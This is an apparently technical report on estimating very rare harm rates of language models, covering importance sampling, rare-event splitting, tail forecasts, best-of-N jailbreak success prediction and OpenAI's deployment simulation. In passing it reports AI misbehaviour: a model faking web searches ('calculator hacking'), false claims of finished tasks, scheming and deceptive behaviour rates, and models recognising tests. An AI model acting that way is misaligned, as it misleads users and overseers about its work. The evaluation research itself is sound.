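θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)ⁿ]

In the self-driving example, the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets this goal, 69 million miles without a death give 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. With 10% prior confidence, the test needs 476 million such miles, well above the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

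The table applies the same formula to an AI model with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 and a goal of 1 in 10 million.

| Prior confidence that the model meets the goal | Clean outputs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 519,000 |
| 50% | about 297,000 |
| 90% | about 75,000 |
| 94% | about 19,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

A test of 3,000 clean outputs would be enough only for a developer whose prior confidence was already at least 94.86%. Prior evidence can greatly reduce the sample size, but a small test is enough only when that evidence already provides nearly all the confidence required. No number of clean outputs can support a limit stricter than the goal unless the developer can justify a further prior belief.

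Prior confidence also carries over only partly to a new version. Suppose a car has driven the required 69 million miles and its developer then updates it. If the developer is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the developer is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original did. The original needed fewer because its testing started from 90% confidence that it met the strict goal, whereas the developer knows only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. AI developers have the same problem because they update models often.

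Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, show that a small test can still limit the expected failure rate. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that a model's harm rate is below 1 in a million, but doesn't know how high the rate would be otherwise. In the worst case, every output would be harmful if the developer is wrong, so the expected harm rate before testing is about 1 in 100. By their formula, 400 harmless test outputs lower this worst-case figure to about 1 in 98,000.

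The same 400 outputs barely reduce the developer's doubt that the harm rate is below 1 in 100,000. In the worst case, the probability that the rate exceeds this threshold falls only from 1% to 0.996%. The test makes very high harm rates implausible but can't rule out a rate just above the threshold. Zhao and colleagues warn that the two calculations have different worst-case priors, and that confusing them makes a system look safer than the evidence justifies.

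Test results that lack detail can also lead to optimistic conclusions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can either miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily. If the records combine both kinds of error into one total, even an analysis intended to be conservative can overstate the monitor's reliability.

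### What the other evidence has to establish

For very rare harms, the developer's confidence has to come mainly from evidence other than counts of harmful outputs. A good record with earlier models helps less than one might expect. If a development process has succeeded every time in n independent projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming no other prior knowledge. Ten earlier models that all met the 1-in-10-million goal would therefore justify about 92% confidence that the next one meets it too. By the formula above, the developer would still need about 55,000 clean outputs. The developer would also need to know that the earlier models actually met the goal and that the new one is similar enough to them for a fair comparison.

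Another approach is to design the system so that no single part has to be extremely reliable. Bishop and colleagues describe this approach at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its software-based protection system was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger reliability claim. Regulators accepted the new figure, and later testing supported it.

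An AI developer could similarly add a separate filter. If the model produces a harmful response once in 1,000 outputs and the filter misses 1% of those responses, 1 output in 100,000 is harmful and reaches the user. Each rate is high enough to measure with thousands of examples. However, the calculation holds only if the 1% miss rate applies to the harmful responses this model produces. If they are the kind the filter tends to miss, almost all of them could get through. Littlewood and Strigini report that even separately written versions of a program tend to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them.

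A developer can also argue that a model can't cause a particular harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. The reviewers found that the company had neither formally defined severe harm nor set a threshold for it. In a separate paper, the company doesn't count harms that happen regularly as severe. Harms that are severe in this sense will rarely appear in a test, so the case for safety depends heavily on the argument that the model can't scheme. Without a threshold, a reader can't tell how strong that argument needs to be.

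## Estimating rates too low to count

Estimating a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 by counting takes millions of test outputs. Several newer methods are designed to need only hundreds or thousands. Some make harmful outputs more common in the sample and then adjust the estimate to correct for this, while others measure failures common enough to count and extrapolate to rarer ones. All of these methods rely on assumptions that counting doesn't require.

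### Importance sampling

Developers often have a less safe version of a model, such as the "helpful-only" versions they use in capability tests. If this version often gives harmful answers, testers can sample answers from it and calculate how likely the model being tested is to write each one. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

For a given prompt, let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes output x, and Q(x) the probability that the variant does. Each is the product of the probabilities of the output's tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. The weight of an output is

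w = P(x)/Q(x)

An output that the variant is 1,000 times as likely to write has a weight of 0.001. Testers sample n outputs from the variant, grade them, and calculate

estimated harm rate = (sum of w over the harmful outputs)/n

Over many repeated tests, this estimate averages out to the true rate, as long as the variant has some chance of producing every harmful output the original could.

Suppose the original model's harm rate on a prompt is 1 in 10,000 and the variant's is one-half. If the two models write the various harmful answers in the same proportions, each harmful output has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 outputs from the variant will be harmful, giving an estimate of 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 4.5% of the rate. Plain counting would need about 5 million outputs from the original model to be as precise.

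Real savings are much smaller, because the weights vary from one output to the next. The effective number of weighted samples measures how much precision this costs:

effective number = (sum of w)²/(sum of w²)

Both sums cover the harmful outputs. With 250 equal weights, the effective number is 250. If one of those outputs had 100 times the weight of the others, it would supply 29% of the estimate, and the effective number would fall to about 12. The standard error, as a fraction of the estimate, is

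√(1/effective number − 1/n)

The effective number therefore determines how precise the estimate is, just as the count of harmful outputs does in an ordinary test. Either one needs to be about 96 for an estimate within 20% of the true rate.

Long outputs make the weights more uneven, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of that ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effective number is about 37% of the number of harmful outputs sampled when outputs are 100 tokens long, and about 2% when they are 400 tokens long.

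### Tests on five models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much harm ordinary tests miss. They sent the 313 StrongREJECT prompts to five open models and sampled 10,000 responses per prompt at temperature 1. The table compares the results with a single response in which the model always chose the most likely next token.

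| Model | Prompts with a harmful answer, single response | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to grading mistakes. If a model never gave a harmful answer but the grader wrongly flagged 1 response in 10,000, about 63% of prompts would still have at least one flag.

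Angell and colleagues then drew 1,000 outputs per prompt from a less safe variant of each model. They report that importance sampling needed 10–20 times fewer samples than plain counting to produce matching estimates, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

That comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 responses contains one harmful answer on average. If it contains exactly one, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so agreement with the count is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. The comparison also leaves out prompts with no harmful answers in the sample, which were 26% of the prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 82% for Olmo 3 7B. Developers would need the method most for these prompts. One estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which is far too low to check by counting.

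In a later test, importance sampling did much worse. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with a budget of 1,024 samples. In three categories of harm, the estimates differed by 31%, 44% and 129% from a count over 10,000 ordinary responses. The effective sample sizes were only about 6, 5 and 1.

The true rates in that test were about 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. At those rates, counting harmful answers in 1,024 ordinary outputs would typically be off by about 19%, 16% and 62% of the true rate, so importance sampling was less accurate than counting. The test comes from the developers of a rival method, and importance sampling isn't meant for harms this common. Still, a developer should check the effective number of samples before assuming that 1,000 weighted samples are as informative as 10,000 ordinary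 ones.

### Harms the variant doesn't produce

Importance sampling fails most dangerously when its estimate is too low but looks precise. Suppose the original model produces one kind of harm at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, for a total of 11 in 100,000. The variant produces the first kind in half of its outputs but the second in only one in a million.

A test of 1,000 outputs from the variant has a 99.9% chance of missing the second kind. If it does, the estimate will be about 1 in 100,000, which is 11 times too low. Its standard error will be only about 3%, and the effective number will be about 500, because both are calculated from the harms the test found.

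The method is still unbiased in this example, meaning that the average estimate over all possible tests equals the true rate. But almost every individual test gives an estimate that is far too low. About one test in 1,000 will include the second kind of harm, with a weight of 0.0001/0.000001 = 100. That single output will raise the estimate to about 10%, roughly 900 times the true rate.

Liu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. They estimated how often a small model wrote toxic stories, and importance sampling came within about 3% of the true rate of 1 in 23,000. They then widened the definition of toxic and reused the samples. The true rate rose to about 1 in 3,500, but the estimate was 58% too low because the samples were concentrated on stories that met the old definition.

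Importance sampling can also miss the harm altogether. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small language models. For the rarest events, a version of importance sampling that searches for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero.

Testers can limit extreme weights by taking some outputs from the original model. If they draw each output from the original with 10% probability and calculate the weights from the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents the occasional wild overestimate, but it does little to find a harm the test would otherwise miss. In a test of 1,000 outputs, about 100 would come from the original, and the chance that at least one of them contains a harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000 is only about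 1%.

### Logit path extrapolation

Logit path extrapolation, which dates from May 2026, also uses a less safe variant but doesn't weight its outputs. (Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities.) Testers blend the two models' logits in different proportions and sample responses from each blend. They measure the harm rate for blends in which harm is fairly common, then plot its logarithm against the original model's share of the blend. They fit a straight line to these points and extend it to 100%.

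In a test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses and did better than importance sampling. The task was to take prompts that had produced no harmful answers in 100 responses and separate those that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 responses from those that produced none.

This result measures how well the method ranks prompts, not how accurately it estimates their rates. Dividing every estimate by ten would leave the score unchanged. The 30-fold saving therefore isn't directly comparable with the 10–20-fold saving from importance sampling, which refers to the accuracy of the estimates.

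The straight line is also only a pattern in the data, and no theory guarantees that it continues. Even if it does, small errors grow as the line extends. Suppose the harm rate is 10% when the original model's share of the blend is 70%, and 1% when it is 80%. A line through these two points predicts a rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. With 100 responses per blend, the 1% comes from a single harmful response, and a second one would have raised the prediction to 8 in 10,000. Fitting more points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

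Like importance sampling, the method can miss a kind of failure that the original model has but the variant lacks. Adding more of the variant won't make that failure more common, so the fitted line will describe only the failures that do become more common.

### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Splitting treats a rare event as a series of more common ones, and it doesn't need a second model. If a response must pass four stages to become a harmful answer, and one in ten of the partial responses that reach each stage passes it, the harm rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Testers can measure each 1-in-10 step with a modest sample.

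The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues applies this idea to text. The original model begins many responses, all with equal weight. At several points, the testers pause and group the partial responses by how likely they seem to become harmful. They copy responses in the higher-risk groups and drop some from the crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. At the end, they add up the weights of the harmful responses.

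Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial responses look suspicious. Together they have a weight of 1/100. The testers replace them with 500 copies, each with a weight of 1/50,000, and let the model finish each copy separately. If 25 of the finished responses are harmful, they add 25/50,000, or 1 in 2,000, to the estimated rate. But the 500 copies come from only ten beginnings, so they contain less information than 500 independent responses.

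The estimate is unbiased however the testers form the groups, but poor grouping makes it very imprecise. In one toxic-story test, the true rate was about 1 in 80,000. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early in the response and a toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as plain counting. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as plain counting. Even with the best grouping, the spread of estimates across runs was larger than the rate itself.

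On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's errors in the same three categories of harm were 14%, 16% and 26%, less than half those of importance sampling. When the researchers widened the definition of toxic, most of the method's estimates were within about 2% of the true rate. It was also accurate under this wider definition because all its responses came from the original model.

Parulekar and Liu show that the choice of method can depend on which errors matter more. Their splitting method generally did best when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates alike. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily, another method could score better because it tended to overestimate. For a developer with a high loss ratio, it still seems better to use the more accurate estimate and add an explicit safety margin than to rely on a method that tends to overestimate, because the size of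 its bias is unknown.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer may also want to know the highest harm rate among all the prompts users will send. Anthropic's Gumbel-tail method forecasts this from a much smaller set of test prompts.

Let θ be the harm rate for one prompt. The testers estimate θ for every test prompt and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln θ)

A higher rate gives a higher score. According to extreme value theory, the largest values in a big sample tend, under fairly general conditions, to follow one of three patterns. The method assumes the one known as the Gumbel distribution. If that distribution has location μ and scale s, the share of prompts with scores above ψ is

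1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/s))

For high scores, the inner exponential is very small. Since 1 − exp(−z) is almost equal to z when z is small, the share is approximately exp(−(ψ − μ)/s). Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln(share of prompts above ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/s

Testers fit this line to the ten highest scores. Among N prompts in deployment, the highest score should be near the level that 1 in N prompts exceeds. Setting the share to 1/N gives ψ ≈ μ + s × ln N. Converting the score back to a rate gives

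−ln θ ≈ exp(−μ) × N⁻ˢ

Suppose that 1 in 100 test prompts has a harm rate of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a rate of at least 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase does the same. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a rate of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 a rate of about 1 in 60.

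The forecast depends heavily on a few test prompts. If the 1-in-1,000 prompt had a rate of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the exponent would shrink by only a sixth with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1 in 3,000, some 50 times lower.

Anthropic tested the method on 19 kinds of dangerous request, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the prompts gave an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

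The method underestimated only a third of the time, which helps if a false pass is the worse error, but many of its forecasts would still falsely reassure a developer. It did better at forecasting how many prompts would exceed a given harm rate, where it was typically off by a factor of six or seven.

In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer to each prompt instead of sampling responses and grading them. This is quick, but it leaves out every other harmful answer. A smaller test that sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Its prompts had fairly high harm rates, which leave less room for large errors on a logarithmic scale.

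The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and it doesn't provide a margin of error. The tests extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many prompts, so a forecast for a billion prompts would go far beyond the evidence.

Angell and colleagues use a simpler calculation. They estimate the chance that at least one of N new prompts has a harm rate above some level as 1 − Fᴺ, where F is the share of test prompts at or below that level. They report that this gave reliable predictions for reworded StrongREJECT prompts. But if no test prompt exceeds the level, F is 1 and the predicted chance is zero. The Gumbel fit is one way to estimate the chance of harm rates higher than any in the test.

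### Predicting success over many attempts

An attacker can also send the same request many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts how many requests will eventually get a harmful answer. Its method, SABER, starts with the number of successes in a few attempts at each request.

SABER fits a beta-binomial model to these counts, choosing the Beta(a, b) distribution of success rates that makes the counts most probable. Some earlier methods, such as one described in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), instead fit the distribution to each problem's observed success share, which is unreliable when attempts are few.

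A request with success rate θ resists N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging over the beta distribution gives the share of requests that resist all N:

B(a, b + N)/B(a, b) ≈ constant × N⁻ᵃ

Here B is the same function as in the beta-binomial formula, and the approximation holds when N is large. The constant cancels if testers start from the share that resisted the n attempts they made:

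share resisting N attempts ≈ share resisting n attempts × (n/N)ᵃ

For example, suppose 40% of requests resist 100 attempts and the fitted a is 0.4. The share resisting 1,000 attempts should be 40% × 0.1⁰·⁴, or about 16%, so the attacker should succeed on the other 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attack methods, two models and two graders. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted success over 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler calculation had an average error of 12.04 points, because it set the success rate to zero for every request with no successes in 100 attempts. SABER's prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, by as much as 6 points.

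The true success rates over 1,000 attempts were between 72% and 100%, so these tests don't show that the method works for rare harms. An error of 1.66 percentage points would be more than 16 times a limit of 0.1%. If no attempt succeeds, SABER can't produce a useful estimate, because every beta distribution concentrated close enough to zero fits the result about equally well.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that testers who make n attempts per request can't determine the chance of success over more than n attempts, even with an unlimited number of requests. They can estimate only the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ from the counts, and success over more attempts also depends on the averages of higher powers.

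Testing each request once can't show how many requests would yield a harmful answer after repeated attempts. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed. If every request has a 1% success rate, 63% of requests will yield a harmful answer within 100 attempts. If 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the figure will stay at 1%.

A hundred attempts provide much more information, but they hardly distinguish a success rate of 1 in 100,000 from zero. That difference has little effect on a prediction for 1,000 attempts but a very large effect on one for 100,000. To account for rates too low to measure, SABER assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution. Its confidence interval allows for error in the fitted values of a and b, but not for the possibility that the rates follow some other distribution.

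### Grading the outputs most likely to be harmful

Stratified sampling with reweighting helps when a developer can generate or collect far more outputs than it can grade. A classifier that takes little compute sorts the outputs into groups by risk. Graders then examine a larger share of the high-risk group than of the rest, and the testers weight each group's harm rate by that group's share of all outputs.

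Suppose a developer has a million outputs, 100 of them harmful. The classifier puts 10,000 outputs in a high-risk group, which contains 90 of the harmful ones. Grading 2,000 outputs at random would probably find none. Grading 1,000 from the high-risk group and 1,000 from the rest would find about nine in the high-risk group and probably none in the rest. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the outputs would give an estimate of 0.01 × 0.9% + 0.99 × 0, or 9 in 100,000, close to the true 10 in 100,000.

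The developer still can't rule out an overall rate about 30 times the estimate. The low-risk group makes up 99% of the total, and a thousand clean outputs from it leave a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on its harm rate. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean outputs from that group alone.

Dobi and colleagues use a more flexible version at Pinterest. Each item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and its risk score, and the system divides by that chance to correct the estimate. A small constant in the formula lets even items with a score of zero enter the sample. In three policy areas, this sampling method raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest expects to detect changes of 5–6.5% in weekly averages.

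Pinterest also reports an effective number of weighted samples, calculated with the same formula as above. But the sums cover all sampled items, weighted by views, so the result isn't comparable with an effective number of harmful outputs. Dobi and colleagues warn that when violations are very rare, a few items with high weights can dominate the estimate. A widely viewed violation that the classifier rated as safe is one such item.

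This method reduces how many outputs the developer must grade, but not how many it must generate. If harm occurs once in 10 million outputs, the developer still needs to generate tens of millions to be likely to get a harmful one.

### Guaranteed bounds

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the harm rate for one prompt that is certain to hold for the chosen grader. The method treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at each token, and searches the branches that seem most likely to become harmful. Whenever the grader marks a partial response as harmful, the program adds that branch's exact probability to a running total.

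The total can't exceed the true harm rate, however badly the search performs, because it includes only the probabilities of distinct harmful branches. If the search finds two, with probabilities of 3 and 2 in 10 million, the harm rate is at least 5 in 10 million. This holds only if a harmful partial response stays harmful whatever follows. The grader's mistakes also affect the total. Several of the experiments used a keyword list as the grader, which could flag a harmless sentence.

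With only 1,000 generated tokens, the method often gave a lower bound above zero when ordinary sampling produced no harmful outputs. The highest lower bound was 1.34 in a million. The matching upper bound, from the usual Clopper-Pearson calculation, was 10%, about 75,000 times higher. Across the experiments, the upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%.

The method can therefore prove that a model exceeds a very strict limit on a given prompt, but not that it meets the limit. A guaranteed upper bound that low would require finding harmless branches that add up to almost 100% of the probability, and even a 128-token response has far too many branches for that.

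### Comparing the estimates with a release threshold

The table lists what each method requires and how far its results can support a release decision.

| Method | Who can run it | Precise enough for a release threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Testers with the model's weights and a less safe variant | Yes, if the effective number is high and the variant covers every relevant kind of harm |
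| Logit path extrapolation | Testers who can blend the token scores of both models | Not yet; it can pick out prompts for further testing |
| Weighted ensemble | Testers who can pause and copy responses; the best version also reads internal activations | Only if repeated runs agree closely |
| Gumbel-tail method | Anyone who can sample repeatedly; token probabilities make it cheaper | Only if the forecast is far from the limit |
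| SABER | Anyone who can sample repeatedly | For limits on success over about ten times as many attempts as tested, when success is common |
| Stratified sampling | Anyone with a large pool of outputs and a risk score | Yes, with enough grading of low-risk outputs |
| Guaranteed lower bound | Testers with token probabilities and internal activations | It can fail a model but not pass one |

How far below the limit an estimate must be depends on the method's typical error. An importance-sampling estimate with an effective number of 100 has a relative standard error of about 10%, so it can be fairly close to the limit if the variant is suitable. A Gumbel-tail forecast that is typically off by a factor of 50 would have to be less than one-fiftieth of the limit to be reassuring.

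Several of these methods also estimate the harm rate for one prompt at a time, whereas a release threshold usually applies to a whole distribution of prompts. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 gets a harmful answer 10% of the time and the others never do. The overall harm rate is 1 in 10,000, but a test of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of including none that can get a harmful answer. In that case, the test would estimate a rate of zero even if it measured each prompt's rate perfectly.

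Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated harm rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each StrongREJECT prompt 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one prompt, Phi-4's estimated harm rate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. When the researchers checked 100 ordinary responses per prompt, the share of prompts that produced any harm rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 with the worst rewordings. If importance sampling reduces the number of outputs a developer needs, the developer should probably use much of that reduction to test more prompts.

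Harms that the variant misses are harder to deal with. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the importance sampling estimate is 1 in a million. To pass, the developer must also show that any missed harms have a combined rate below 9 in a million. Showing this with a clean test of the original model would take about 333,000 outputs, more than the 299,572 needed without importance sampling. Importance sampling saves outputs only if the developer has other evidence that the variant covers the harms that matter, such as a test showing that it reproduces the original model's known failures.

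## When more samples stop helping

The sample sizes calculated so far limit only sampling error, which shrinks as a test grows. Even with unlimited samples, the rate a test measures can differ from the rate in real use, a difference statisticians call bias.

Developers can measure bias only by comparing a pre-release estimate with the rate observed after release. OpenAI has done this for several models, using a method it calls Deployment Simulation.

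### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues start with a random sample of messages that users sent to an older model. They keep each conversation up to that message and replace the older model's reply with one from the new model. An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Next, the testers finalise the grading instructions for each category and use the share of replies that the grader flags as their forecast. After release, they apply the same instructions to real traffic and compare the two rates.

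The team studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it forecast rates for 20 categories, from harassment to false claims of having finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so even a perfect forecast would describe only part of the model's use.

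### The smallest new problem an audit can rule out

The team also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for the audit to find it reliably. It assumed that there were at most 10 new kinds and that the audit would notice any that occurred at least 10 times in the sample. It accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one kind that was common enough to matter. Dividing that 5% equally among the 10 kinds, as in a Bonferroni correction, allows each a 0.5% chance of occurring nine times or fewer.

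Let λ be the expected number of occurrences, which is the sample size N multiplied by the rate. For a rare behaviour in a large sample, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so λ has to satisfy

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.05/10 = 0.005

The solution is λ = 20. An expected count of 10 would be too low, because the sample would then contain nine or fewer cases about 46% of the time. The smallest detectable rate is

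20/N

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 items from GPT-5.4's real traffic. For a sample of that size, the limit is 2.9 per 100,000. With 200,000 items it would be 10 per 100,000, and lowering it to 1 in a million would take 20 million items.

An audit that could recognise a new problem from a single case would do better. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the rule of three for many categories. With M possible categories and a total error of α, the upper bound on the rate of any category that didn't appear is ln(M/α)/N. For 10 categories, 5% error and 700,000 items, the bound is 0.76 per 100,000, just over a quarter of OpenAI's limit. To use this bound, the auditor would have to be able to spot one strange reply among 700,000.

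OpenAI's calculation assumes perfect recall, meaning the audit never misses a kind of misbehaviour that occurs 10 times or more. If the audit found each such kind only 90% of the time, it would have about a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten new kinds. A larger sample wouldn't help unless the extra cases made the behaviour easier to notice.

The only evidence that the audit has good recall is one successful retrospective test. It found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behaviour was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence. One success in one trial gives a 95% lower bound on recall of 5%.

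### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment Simulation usually predicted correctly whether a harm would become more or less common. Across three releases, the real rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts.

Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe response in that part of the test, so the results couldn't show a change in either direction. In the other ten cases, the prompts were right seven times. The simulation was right in all seven of those cases and in five of the six that the prompts missed. That is encouraging, although three of the five involved the same category in successive models.

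Predicting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score, based on the probability each forecast assigned to the observed count, was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers don't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so they can't use the simulation only where it works best.

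The team registered its forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then revised them afterwards without looking at the real rates. After seeing those rates, it corrected two errors. One was a previous rate entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look better compared with the no-change forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases, with much larger errors in a few cases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in the forecast for calculator hacking. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate roughly tripled.

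### How little a larger sample would have changed

For a low harm rate, the standard error as a fraction of the rate is approximately

1/√(np) = 1/√(expected number of harmful outputs)

With 25 harmful outputs, this relative sampling error is already down to 20%.

Sampling error can't explain why the calculator-hacking forecast was so low. If the simulation contained about 200,000 replies, as many as the team sampled from GPT-5.2's traffic, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70 cases, give or take 8, but the forecast corresponds to about three. A simulation ten times larger would probably have given a similarly low estimate with less sampling error.

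The table combines bias and sampling error on a logarithmic scale, where a bias by a factor of B has size ln B and the sampling error is about 1/√k for k harmful outputs. The squares of the two errors add, so the typical total error is a factor of exp(√((ln B)² + 1/k)).

| Harmful outputs found | No bias | 1.5-fold bias | 3-fold bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 3.34 |
| 25 | 1.22 | 1.57 | 3.05 |
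| 100 | 1.11 | 1.52 | 3.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

If a test's estimate has a 1.5-fold bias, finding 10,000 harmful outputs instead of 25 takes 400 times as many test outputs but reduces the typical error only from 1.57-fold to 1.50-fold. Bias of this size exceeds the sampling error once the test has found about six harmful outputs.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a way to tell the two apart. The developer simulates a model that is already in use, then compares the simulated rate with the real one. If the simulation found k₁ cases and real traffic contained k₂, an unbiased simulation should put the two rates within a factor of

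exp(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

of each other about 90% of the time. With 25 cases in each sample, that factor is 1.59, so a threefold gap would be strong evidence of bias. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median gap was 1.2-fold for harmful content, and most of the gaps were small enough to be chance. For deceptive and other misaligned behaviour the median was 1.5-fold, and several gaps were too large for chance to explain.

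### Changed prompts and imperfect copies of the product

A forecast based on old conversations can be wrong because people use the new model differently (distribution shift) or because the testing setup doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again after its release, using conversations from its own traffic. Any gap between that simulation and the real rates had to come from the setup. The gap between the new simulation and the original one showed the effect of using older conversations.

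The setup caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem it has since fixed. Preparing the conversations can also introduce errors. OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that removing personal details from conversations led the grader to wrongly flag some replies as fabricated.

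Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web page or a code repository may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses. When a model compared a real session with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the imitator had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

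Changes in the prompts were a smaller but not negligible problem in these releases. For the typical category, the rate varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. Using only the most recent conversations might reduce the error, but they can't show what users will do with an ability the old model lacked.

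Bias is likely to be greater when testers write the conversations themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports a test in which simulated users tried to draw out unsafe replies about self-harm. The unsafe share was 9.9% for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.3% for the model it was replacing, a statistically significant difference. Experiments with real users showed no increase. The difference on the test was unlikely to be due to chance, but statistical significance couldn't show that it would appear in ordinary use.

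### Models that recognise tests

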